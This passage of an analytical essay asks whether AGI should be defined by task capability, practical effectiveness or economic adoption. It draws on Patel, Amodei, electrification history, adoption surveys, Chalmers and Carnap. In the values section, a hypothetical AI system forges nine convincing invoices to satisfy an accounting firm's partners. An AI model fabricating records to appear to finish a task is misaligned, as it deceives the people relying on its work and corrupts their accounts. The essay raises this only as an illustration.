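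The rejected code makes a stronger case for widening the definition. A model that fixes the stated problem but ignores the project's conventions can pass the test without producing what the maintainers wanted. The agent in METR's 2025 study could have found out what they wanted, since the projects were well documented and their developers held discussions in public. Learning what a workplace expects without being told is much like what Sternberg calls practical ability. A defender of the first position can answer that such learning is ordinary reading and reasoning, which the model failed to apply. If better instructions fix the problem, as METR expects, the model could already write acceptable code but did not routinely check what was acceptable.

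The studies give less support to counting skill at getting work adopted as part of intelligence, because they hardly tested it. METR's agents couldn't reply to a maintainer's objections, and the freelance projects involved no contact with the client. To test this skill, researchers could let an agent answer the maintainers' comments, revise its code and argue for its approach, then count how many more submissions the maintainers merged. The researchers would also have to check the code afterwards, in case the agent had got better at arguing instead of programming.

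## Does slow adoption show missing ability?

We could look at how much firms pay for an AI system's work instead of asking maintainers or clients to judge it. In December 2025, Patel changed his definition of AGI because of this evidence.

### Easier than hiring someone

Patel points out that companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and risky. A new bookkeeper, for example, may need months to learn how the firm and its clients work. He thinks an AI with human-like abilities would be much easier to take on. It could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes and pick up whatever the firm's other AI workers had learned. A firm that liked one copy could start another without an interview.

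He reasons that firms would therefore rush to buy such an AI. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies would pay trillions for a good substitute. Since AI developers were earning a tiny fraction of that, he concludes that the models lacked abilities human workers have. Byrnes's argument about the capable immigrant supports the same conclusion.

If someone had shown Patel Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It had the general understanding and reasoning that he once thought were enough for AGI, but it didn't automate anything close to half of it. He decided that there was more to intelligence and work than he had realised, and he expects to reach the same conclusion again in 2030.

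Patel thinks the main missing ability is learning on the job. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her recent work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model to do that. But Patel doubts it would be worth building a training programme for the way one lab prepares its slides, and then another for the biologist's next small task. People are valuable because they can learn such things from a few comments and some practice.

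If he is right, his old definition needed to include learning but not adoption. The definitions from Chollet and from Hendrycks and colleagues already include learning. The accounting firm wouldn't need to know how much money a system's developer makes to find out that the system doesn't learn on the job.

A longer version of Patel's essay suggests another reason for the low revenue. The best knowledge workers produce a disproportionate share of the value, so a model that matches the median worker may be worth much less than its scores suggest. Such a model could still be a "competent AGI" on Morris and colleagues' scale, and its low revenue would show only that it fell short of the best people.

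### Amodei's reply

In February 2026, Patel put his argument to Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic. One section of their conversation, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, is headed "Is diffusion cope?" ("cope" is slang for a comforting excuse). Amodei answered that diffusion takes time even when the model is good enough.

He gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Developers can set it up on their own and start using it at once, but he says large companies adopt it many months later than start-ups do. Their lawyers have to approve it, it has to pass security and compliance checks, and somebody has to set up access for everyone. Their leaders have to decide it's worth, say, $50 million, and then explain to managers two levels down how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. Some old software may also need rewriting, which Claude could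 do if somebody told it to.

Amodei describes two fast curves, one for what models can do and a later one for their spread through the economy. By his account, Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. He thinks trillions in revenue might arrive a year or two after extremely powerful AI, or possibly five, though he doubts it would take that long.

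He sells the product, so he has a reason to blame customers' procedures instead of the models. But he doesn't claim that AI has already reached AGI. He guesses that extremely powerful AI is one to three years away, and he says models need to get better at using a computer screen before firms can deploy them more widely. Patel accepts that diffusion might cause a slight slowdown, so they disagree mostly about how large the delay is.

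Patel could point out that firms already manage to arrange a contract, a log-in and access to clients' accounts for a remote bookkeeper. But firms have had a long time to make hiring routine, and their insurers know roughly what an employee's mistakes cost. They have no such experience with the first AI bookkeeper, though by the hundredth, taking one on might be as easy as hiring a person. AI would then spread quickly even if firms used it only to fill ordinary vacancies. If a fifth of knowledge workers left their jobs each year (an invented figure) and AI filled every vacancy, it would be doing a fifth of the work within a year.

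Ability is easier to judge in workplaces with few of these obstacles. Patel has spent years trying to build AI tools for his own podcast, where he doesn't have to wait for a procurement department. He says models do "a seven-out-of-ten job" of picking the best clips from a transcript, but he can't teach them to improve as he could teach an employee, so he still hires people. The models' limits explain this better than slow institutions do.

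Anthropic's staff also face unusually few barriers to using the company's own models. Some of its engineers no longer write any code. Yet Amodei estimated that coding models sped up the company's overall work by only 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. Legal and security checks at other companies can't explain why that figure wasn't higher. Missing ability may not fully explain it, because developing AI also takes computing power and work other than coding.

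Amodei doubts that an inability to learn on the job holds coding agents back, because an agent can read a whole codebase and get much of what a new employee would take months to learn. Patel answers that code is unusual because so much of the necessary knowledge is written down. The restaurant's accounts are more like the jobs he has in mind, because the system could read every file in the folder and find no record that the owner's brother had the missing invoices.

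### From a model to a changed office

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new capability to its effects on society into four stages. The measures in the table come from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, and the examples apply the stages to bookkeeping.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A model learns to match invoices with payments | Benchmarks |
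| Products | A company builds the model into accounting software | Trials of how much it helps people |
| Early adoption | Some accountants learn when to trust it | Surveys |
| Organisational change | Firms change who checks the books, and insurers rewrite their policies | Economic statistics |

Each stage limits the speed of adoption separately, so a better model may be easier for accountants to learn without making an insurer's committee meet any sooner. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are now obvious.

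The guide also warns against assuming that people use the models they have access to. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, to ChatGPT, less than 1% of users were using them on any given day. OpenAI then released GPT-5 with a switch that turned thinking on automatically for some requests, and use rose dramatically. Usage limits for people who didn't pay may explain some of the earlier low use. Even so, the models had the ability to reason for most of a year before many people benefited from it, and a change in the product accounted for much of the increase in use.

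Narayanan similarly notes in his slides that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but that people use it in only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. If AI saved a quarter of that time, labour productivity would rise by only about 0.1 to 0.9%, the range he gives.

He adds that slow adoption can also limit ability, because AI now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. If a developer's system never handles real restaurants' books, the developer will find it harder to improve its bookkeeping for them. Slow adoption would then be one cause of the missing ability, so Patel would be right that the ability is missing and Amodei would be right that adoption takes time.

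### Electric motors in old factories

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared computers, which had so far done little for measured productivity, with electric power, which factories took decades to adopt. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and their share took about two more decades to reach half. It was about 78% by 1929 (Devine, 1983), 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

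A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes three steps in the switch to electric power. Factories first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. Later they used smaller motors, each driving a group of machines through a shorter shaft. Finally they gave every machine its own motor and got rid of the shafts.

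Most of the benefit came with the last step. Without shafts, a factory could arrange its machines in the order the work required. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that buildings could be lighter and single-storey, materials moved through them faster, and owners could change one department without stopping the whole plant. American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about thirty years. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

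Anyone who judged electric motors by their sales in 1899 would have badly underestimated them. The popular system in the accounting firm may be at a similar stage to electric motors when factories used a large motor to turn their old shafts. Staff have adopted the system but kept the rest of their routine, including rechecking the work by hand.

Economic conditions also contributed to the delay. David and Wright say that many old plants still worked well enough that replacing them wouldn't have paid. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, as large power stations took over from small plants inside factories. Industrial workers' wages then rose by 50 to 70% relative to other prices in about a decade, largely because mass immigration from Europe had ended. Part of the productivity growth came from these changes in the labour market. The 1920s were also a good time to invest in new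 buildings.

Patel's best answer is that a motor can't redesign a factory, but a human-like AI could plan a firm's new routines, explain them to the staff and write to the insurer. This makes electrification a better guide to today's tools than to the AGI he imagines. But even that AGI would need people's agreement, and an accounting firm may not want to pay to change a routine that works tolerably well.

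### A $30 trillion comparison

Patel overstated the gap by writing that AI developers' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low, or a factor of 10,000. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief, and Anthropic's was at least $9 billion. Both figures project recent revenue over a full year. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, the combined $29 billion was too low by a factor of about 1,000.

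The gap has since narrowed. In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. In August, Reuters had reported, from a single source, that Anthropic's run rate passed $65 billion by the end of July. Together these come to about $135 billion, and $30 trillion is about 220 times that. The dates don't quite match, and the companies may calculate their figures differently.

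Revenue also depends on price. Suppose all of this money paid for work that people would otherwise have done. The share of knowledge work it bought would then depend on how much AI charged for the same work:

| | Combined run rate | Share if AI costs as much as a person | Share if it costs a tenth | Share if it costs a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $29 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
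| September 2026 | $135 billion | 0.45% | 4.5% | 45% |

AI was certainly not doing 45% of knowledge work in September 2026, since much of the revenue comes from uses like homework help or from tools that staff use alongside their normal work. But the table shows that revenue could remain far below the wage bill even if AI took over a great deal of work. Patel himself expects fierce competition between developers to continue, and competition tends to push prices down towards the cost of running the models. He writes that companies would be willing to pay trillions for AGI, but they wouldn't have to if three developers offered it cheaply.

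Limited supply can also slow adoption. Amodei says a developer has to order data centres a year or two before it needs them. If he bought enough computing power for $1 trillion of revenue and only $800 billion arrived, Anthropic would go bankrupt. He therefore plans for less and accepts that Anthropic may not be able to meet demand. So a developer that built AGI tomorrow would not have the machines to sell trillions of dollars' worth of it next year.

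These corrections don't make it plausible that AI in 2025 could already do most knowledge work, because both the price and the supply would have to be very unusual to explain a gap of 1,000. But the corrections do make revenue a poor measure of how much ability is missing. The gap shrank by a factor of nearly five in about nine months, and revenue alone doesn't show how much of that came from better models and how much from firms finishing their security checks. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* similarly suggests that firms' use of AI and spending on it may be a fairly reliable signal of its value, though obstacles to adoption weaken that signal.

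### How many firms use AI

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely depending on which firms are surveyed. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, used a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey of businesses. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one part of the business. Those firms employed 32% of workers, because large firms use AI more.

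*The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) gives more recent Census figures, from October 2026. About 41% of firms with at least 250 employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 24% of firms with 20 to 49 employees. In September 2025, the figures were 7 to 13%, depending on firm size. The Bureau then broadened its question from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function, which may explain most of the increase.

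*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of the executives' firms used AI. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) reports that 86% of small American businesses whose owners had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme used AI. Owners who sign up for such a programme are probably keener on new tools than most.

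The surveys more consistently show that use is shallow. Only 15% of the Goldman Sachs businesses had fully integrated AI into their core operations. In the Census survey, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Among firms whose workers used it for their own tasks, 65% used it for three or fewer tasks. The executives who used AI averaged 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years.

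Patel would expect this pattern of wide use with small benefits if the models can do only parts of most jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it if firms had bought the tools but not yet rearranged the work, so these surveys can't show which explanation is right.

### Changing the firm or changing the model

We could separate the explanations by keeping the model the same and comparing firms. If two accounting firms have the same kinds of clients and access to the same model, but one uses it for everything within a month and the other takes two years, the difference must come from the firms. We could also follow the same firms as models improve. If their use stays flat for a year and then jumps within weeks of a better model's release, the older model's lack of ability was probably holding them back. Both explanations could be true of the same firm, since it may need a better model and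 a new routine.

Bonney and colleagues found that 50 to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI in some part of the business. The rest could buy the same models but didn't use AI at all. Yotzov and colleagues found that AI use was higher among younger and more productive firms. These findings suggest that a firm's organisation affects adoption, although neither study compares firms doing exactly the same work. "Professional services", for example, covers both lawyers and engineers, and a model may suit one much better than the other.

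Amodei's contrast between start-ups and large companies comes closer, because it concerns one product and one kind of work. The Census figures, in which larger firms use more AI, don't necessarily contradict it. A large firm counts as a user as soon as one department uses AI, even if most of its staff are still waiting for permission, and software start-ups are very different from the average small business. But Amodei's contrast is a seller's impression of his customers rather than the result of a study.

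The evidence from better models is thinner. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* looked at OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models there moves to the newest one within two months. This shows that customers who have already connected AI to their software can switch quickly, but not that they use more AI in total or that new customers arrive. Amodei estimates that the speed-up within Anthropic rose from 5% to 15–20% in six months as its models improved, but its staff were also getting more practice.

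Nobody seems to have published a study designed to make either comparison properly. An AI developer could run such a study by randomly dividing its existing business customers into four equal groups. The first would get a better model, the second would get help with reorganising their work, the third would get both, and the fourth would get neither, all at the same price and with the same software. If the better model alone raised use from 10 hours a week to 25, and the help alone raised it only to 12, missing ability would be the main obstacle for those firms. An auditor would still have to check the books, because firms might use the better model more without getting better accounts.

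## Is the dispute only about words?

Suppose an AI developer ran that study and everyone accepted the results. They would then agree on how much of the delay in adoption came from the models and how much from the firms. But some might still say that a system is less intelligent because nobody uses it, and others might still deny this. No further study of firms would settle that disagreement, so perhaps it is only about the word "intelligence".

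### Banning the word

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what some word means. He borrows an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, keeping the tree between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everybody agrees about where the man and the squirrel were, so there is nothing left to argue about once the two meanings are distinguished.

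*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) suggests that technical definitions of intelligence may also answer different questions that use the same word. For example, whether a machine thinks by the same processes as people is a different question from whether it thinks as well as they do.

Chalmers tests whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word. The two sides then look for a disagreement that was part of the original dispute and that they can state without the word. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly about words. Two jurors who disagree about whether the defendant is a murderer can drop "murderer" and still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim. People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet will probably find no such disagreement, because they agree about its size and orbit.

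The test gives mixed results for "intelligence":

| Dispute | Without the word | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Did the insurer's ban make the uninsured system less intelligent? | It can do the same work as before, but the firm has stopped using it | Nothing |
| Is a good team player's social skill part of her intelligence? | Her teams do better than predicted, and her IQ doesn't explain why | Nothing about her or her teams |
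| Do firms leave AI unused because it isn't intelligent enough? | Would a better model raise use more than reorganising the work would? | A claim about causes |
| Would a truly intelligent AI spread through the economy within months? | How soon would firms take on a system that learns on the job and finds its own openings? | A forecast |
| Is practical intelligence separate from general intelligence? | Do people who quickly learn a workplace's unwritten rules also do well on reasoning tests? | A question for measurement |

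The test also makes Patel's change of mind between December 2025 and May 2026 look smaller, because his two claims could easily both be true once the contested words are removed. The first is that companies don't pay more for AI because it can't learn on the job. The second is that skill with abstract ideas gives a person little power without authority and trust.

People can also agree only in words, as Chalmers points out. Two executives might both predict AGI by 2030, but one might mean a system that gets full marks on the ten-domain checklist, and the other a system that can automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. They would make very different plans for their staff.

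### One ability or many

Some disagreements about what intelligence is also remain when the word is banned. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two views that researchers often hold without stating them. "Realists" think intelligence is a single capacity, so we can compare people, animals and machines by how much of it they have. "Pluralists" think there are many capacities, each tied to the setting in which it developed, with no common scale.

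A desert ant finds its way home over featureless ground by tracking how far it has walked and in which direction. In a forest, an animal does better by remembering landmarks. A realist can say that both animals solve the same route-planning problem in different ways. A pluralist replies that only an outside observer sees this as a single problem.

This difference affects how researchers interpret results. In 2023 a team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that people largely agreed about what the model did and disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. That resembles the dispute about the squirrel, but Oldenburg and colleagues show that people were also disagreeing about the future. Realists took success in many fields as progress along a path to AGI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had warned against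 this kind of reasoning in 2021, quoting a joke that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Whether GPT-4 was on such a path doesn't depend on the meaning of "intelligence".

A realist tends to add up scores from many tests and to favour regulating AI systems by their general capability. A pluralist tends to report each score separately and to favour regulating by use, so that a medical system has different rules from one that drives a car. Oldenburg and colleagues treat these as the ends of a spectrum and allow for mixtures. They also admit that pluralism can make the word meaningless. If every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, every species that has survived is intelligent.

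Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid this by keeping a general definition of intelligence but giving up the single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. It becomes more general as the range of goals and environments widens, but they think any way of combining that range into one number is arbitrary. One scoring model might give a system 3.56, and another that is about as plausible might give it a very different score. Systems X and Y were a small example of this, with only three environments.

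Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar" intelligence of beings that think as we do. A strange intelligence can combine superhuman ability with mistakes that few people would make. Critics of image-recognition systems point out that a tiny change to a picture can make a system confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. In their view, neither a bizarre failure on one task nor a high score on an IQ test shows whether an AI system has general intelligence.

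The accounting firm therefore can't conclude from nine missing invoices that the test-passing system is stupid. The firm can still decline to use the system for the restaurant, because it needs those invoices whatever else the system can do.

The words "through the use of information" also support the second position. Yudkowsky's comparison with mice included a good singing voice along with persuasion. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition still covers persuasion, because it depends on working out what somebody wants to hear, but excludes good vocal cords and an inherited throne.

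### Carnap's standards for a better concept

People can also agree to give a vague word a more precise meaning. The philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap called this "explication". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the example of "planet". After astronomers found more objects like Pluto, the International Astronomical Union decided in 2006 that a planet must orbit the Sun, be nearly round and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets.

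Carnap judged a replacement for a concept by four standards, all matters of degree. It should be similar enough to the old concept that people can mostly use it in the same places. It should be exact and fruitful, and by fruitful Carnap mainly meant that scientists can state many general laws with it. It should also be simple, but simplicity matters only once it has met the other standards.

These standards can conflict. People once counted whales as fish, but biologists departed from that usage because a category without whales was more useful to them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains. So before rejecting a new definition of intelligence because it sounds odd, we have to ask what we would gain from it.

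The first position does well on similarity because it agrees with what most people would say about the uninsured system and the mathematician. The second fits other things people say, such as calling a good negotiator clever. The third fits badly whenever it counts actual success, because it implies that a system gets smarter when an insurer changes its decision.

The positions rank in nearly the reverse order on exactness. "Has earned $100 billion in profit" is much more exact than anything the other positions offer. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), which applies Carnap's standards to definitions of intelligence, warns that a definition may be imprecise if it relies on words like "broad", "deep" and "complex". The "wide range of environments" in Legg and Hutter's sentence has this fault. Their formula is exact once somebody chooses the reference machine, but nobody can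 calculate it. The ten-domain checklist is in between, because its points are exact but it relies on human judges.

The same paper points out that definitions become less exact when a word means one thing for people and another for machines. It favours words for behaviour that is similar in both. "Obtained the missing invoice" would therefore be a better checklist entry than "understood the restaurant".

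The third position does worst on fruitfulness. Suppose someone asks why firms adopted one bookkeeping system and ignored its rival. "Because it was more intelligent" could be an informative answer if intelligence means reasoning well, or being good at winning people over. If it means being adopted, the answer is only that firms adopted the system because they adopted it. Any definition based on actual success has this problem, but the one in OpenAI's charter does not, because it is based on ability.

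The first position supports some useful generalisations. People with higher intelligence scores tend to get more education, and benchmark scores help to predict which of two models will do more usable work. The second position supports fewer so far. Weidmann and Deming could predict team results from social skill, but researchers have few comparable tests for AI systems. If researchers built such tests and the scores predicted which systems get cooperation from suppliers and insurers, the second position would look much better by this standard.

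A count of money is also the simplest of the definitions, but Carnap ranks simplicity last, so being simple can't make up for failing to explain anything.

### Different jobs for a definition

Carnap's standards leave much undecided because people want definitions for different purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia article, a vague concept can have several replacements at once, none of them the "correct" one. Morris and colleagues hoped that a shared set of AGI levels would help people compare models, assess risks and measure progress. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) doubt that the same standards would be best for all three purposes.

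Researchers who compare models need to give each one the same tasks and tools, and to know roughly how much practice it has had. They have to leave out adoption, or they will rank a model higher because its developer has a better sales team. They also need to know whether the tasks included dealing with people. Otherwise, they may conclude that a new training method makes models better in general when it has only improved them at the parts of work that somebody can do alone.

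A definition meant to warn of danger before release has to include social abilities. A laboratory that tested only mathematics, coding and memory could miss a model that is extremely good at persuading people, and the study of debate champions and canvassers suggests this is a real possibility. A definition that requires adoption is even worse for this purpose, because every unreleased model would count as harmless until it was too late to hold it back.

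Even if a total includes persuasion, a safety team needs to see the persuasion score separately, because the total can hide it. If a model scores 98 out of 100 for persuasion and 40 in each of nine other domains, its average is 45.8, which looks unremarkable. The team also needs to know what the model can do with good tools and encouragement, since somebody will probably try that after release.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give a reason for different standards by applying the idea of "inductive risk" to definitions of AGI. Philosophers of science use this term for the idea that how much evidence we demand for a claim should depend on the harm we would do if we were wrong. If missing a dangerous ability would be much worse than a false alarm, a laboratory should count borderline cases as dangerous. But a firm choosing a bookkeeper might sensibly give no credit for an ability that appears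 once in ten tries.

An economic forecaster who looks only at task capability will expect change too soon, as Patel would have if he had seen Gemini 3 in 2020. Adding practical effectiveness helps, but she still needs to know prices, the supply of computing power and how long firms take to reorganise. She can't use economic success as her measure of the technology, because that is what she is trying to predict.

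Brun (2015) distinguishes redesigning a concept for the sake of theory from making it more exact for purely practical reasons, and a contract mostly needs the latter. Suppose the accounting firm promises its AI vendor a bonus once the system is "as intelligent as a bookkeeper". The vendor will point to an exam score, and the firm will point to the fish supplier's missing invoices. They would do better to agree that the bonus is due when an independent auditor has accepted the accounts of 20 restaurants for three months in a row. The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft illustrates the opposite danger, since a profit threshold can be measurable without showing whether a system is intelligent.

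### Values in the definition

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that no definition of AGI is neutral. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, which, like "health", both describes and evaluates. They list the choices made in well-known definitions. OpenAI's charter puts economically valuable work first. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, while Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test requires a machine to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. Most definitions also test a single agent, although people solve problems in groups.

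Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also question the assumption behind Legg and Hutter's definition that intelligence is only about reaching goals, not choosing good ones. On that view, an agent could be extremely intelligent and devote itself to making as many paperclips as possible. They suggest that intelligence could instead include the ability to judge which goals are worthwhile. The system that forges nine convincing invoices to satisfy the partners would then score lower for not questioning the goal.

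If we ban the word "intelligence", the two sides still disagree about whether developers should build machines that question their instructions. That is a dispute about values and should be argued separately. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want people whom AI is likely to harm to have a say in such choices, which technical experts and companies now mostly make. They accept that definitions tied more closely to social settings might be harder to measure and compare.

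Their argument doesn't make every result a matter of opinion. People's values affect whether a test includes getting invoices from a supplier, but whether the system gets them is a matter of fact.

### Separate words, and the question that comes back

We can avoid these confusions by using separate words for task capability, practical effectiveness and uptake. Carnap similarly separated two meanings of "confirmed". Scientists may say that evidence confirms a theory because it makes the theory likely, or because it makes the theory more likely than before. A medical test that raises the chance of a rare disease from 1% to 10% confirms the diagnosis in the second sense, but the patient probably doesn't have the disease. Mixing the two meanings had led to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other, and separating them removed the problem. Switching between the two readings of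 "getting adopted" is the same kind of mistake.

Peter Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, objected that Carnap's method changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Someone who asks whether machines are intelligent may likewise feel that a table of scores doesn't answer the question. Carnap replied that such problems often come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so replacing the old question with a sharper one is an improvement. His reply seems right for the uninsured system, where dropping the old question loses nothing we need to know. It is less convincing for someone who wants to know whether a machine understands anything, because none of the separate terms covers understanding.

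Chalmers says that once we know everything else about these things, asking which of them "intelligence" really means is only asking how people use the word, which a survey could settle. He compares this with debates about physicalism and free will, where he thinks philosophers should ask what they wanted the concept for and then see what can serve that purpose.

People may have good reasons to fight over a word. Oda, in *Metalinguistic Negotiations and Cross-Linguistic Disputes*, describes arguments in which each side uses a word to show how everyone should use it. If one person calls a racehorse an athlete and another denies it, they may agree about how fast it runs but disagree about whether "athlete" ought to cover horses. "Intelligence" is worth fighting over because it carries prestige. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* claims that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic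 each use a definition that suits their own plans and account of the risks. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a field's concepts determine what it counts as evidence and progress, so the winner of the argument may influence what researchers work on for years.

Chalmers says that words matter in contracts, and when they affect how people treat something, as "torture" and "terrorism" do. The two sides can then argue directly about the consequences of using a word a certain way. Someone who wants "intelligence" to include social skill could say that laboratories would otherwise fail to test for manipulation. An opponent could reply that, under that definition, newspapers would call a charming but unreliable product intelligent, and customers would trust it with their accounts.

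Even with separate words, the accounting firm's partners would still have the practical problem of weighing each system's three scores against each other, as they did with X and Y. They could at least weigh them for a particular job. For the restaurant, they would want to know how the system behaves when the folder is nine invoices short.
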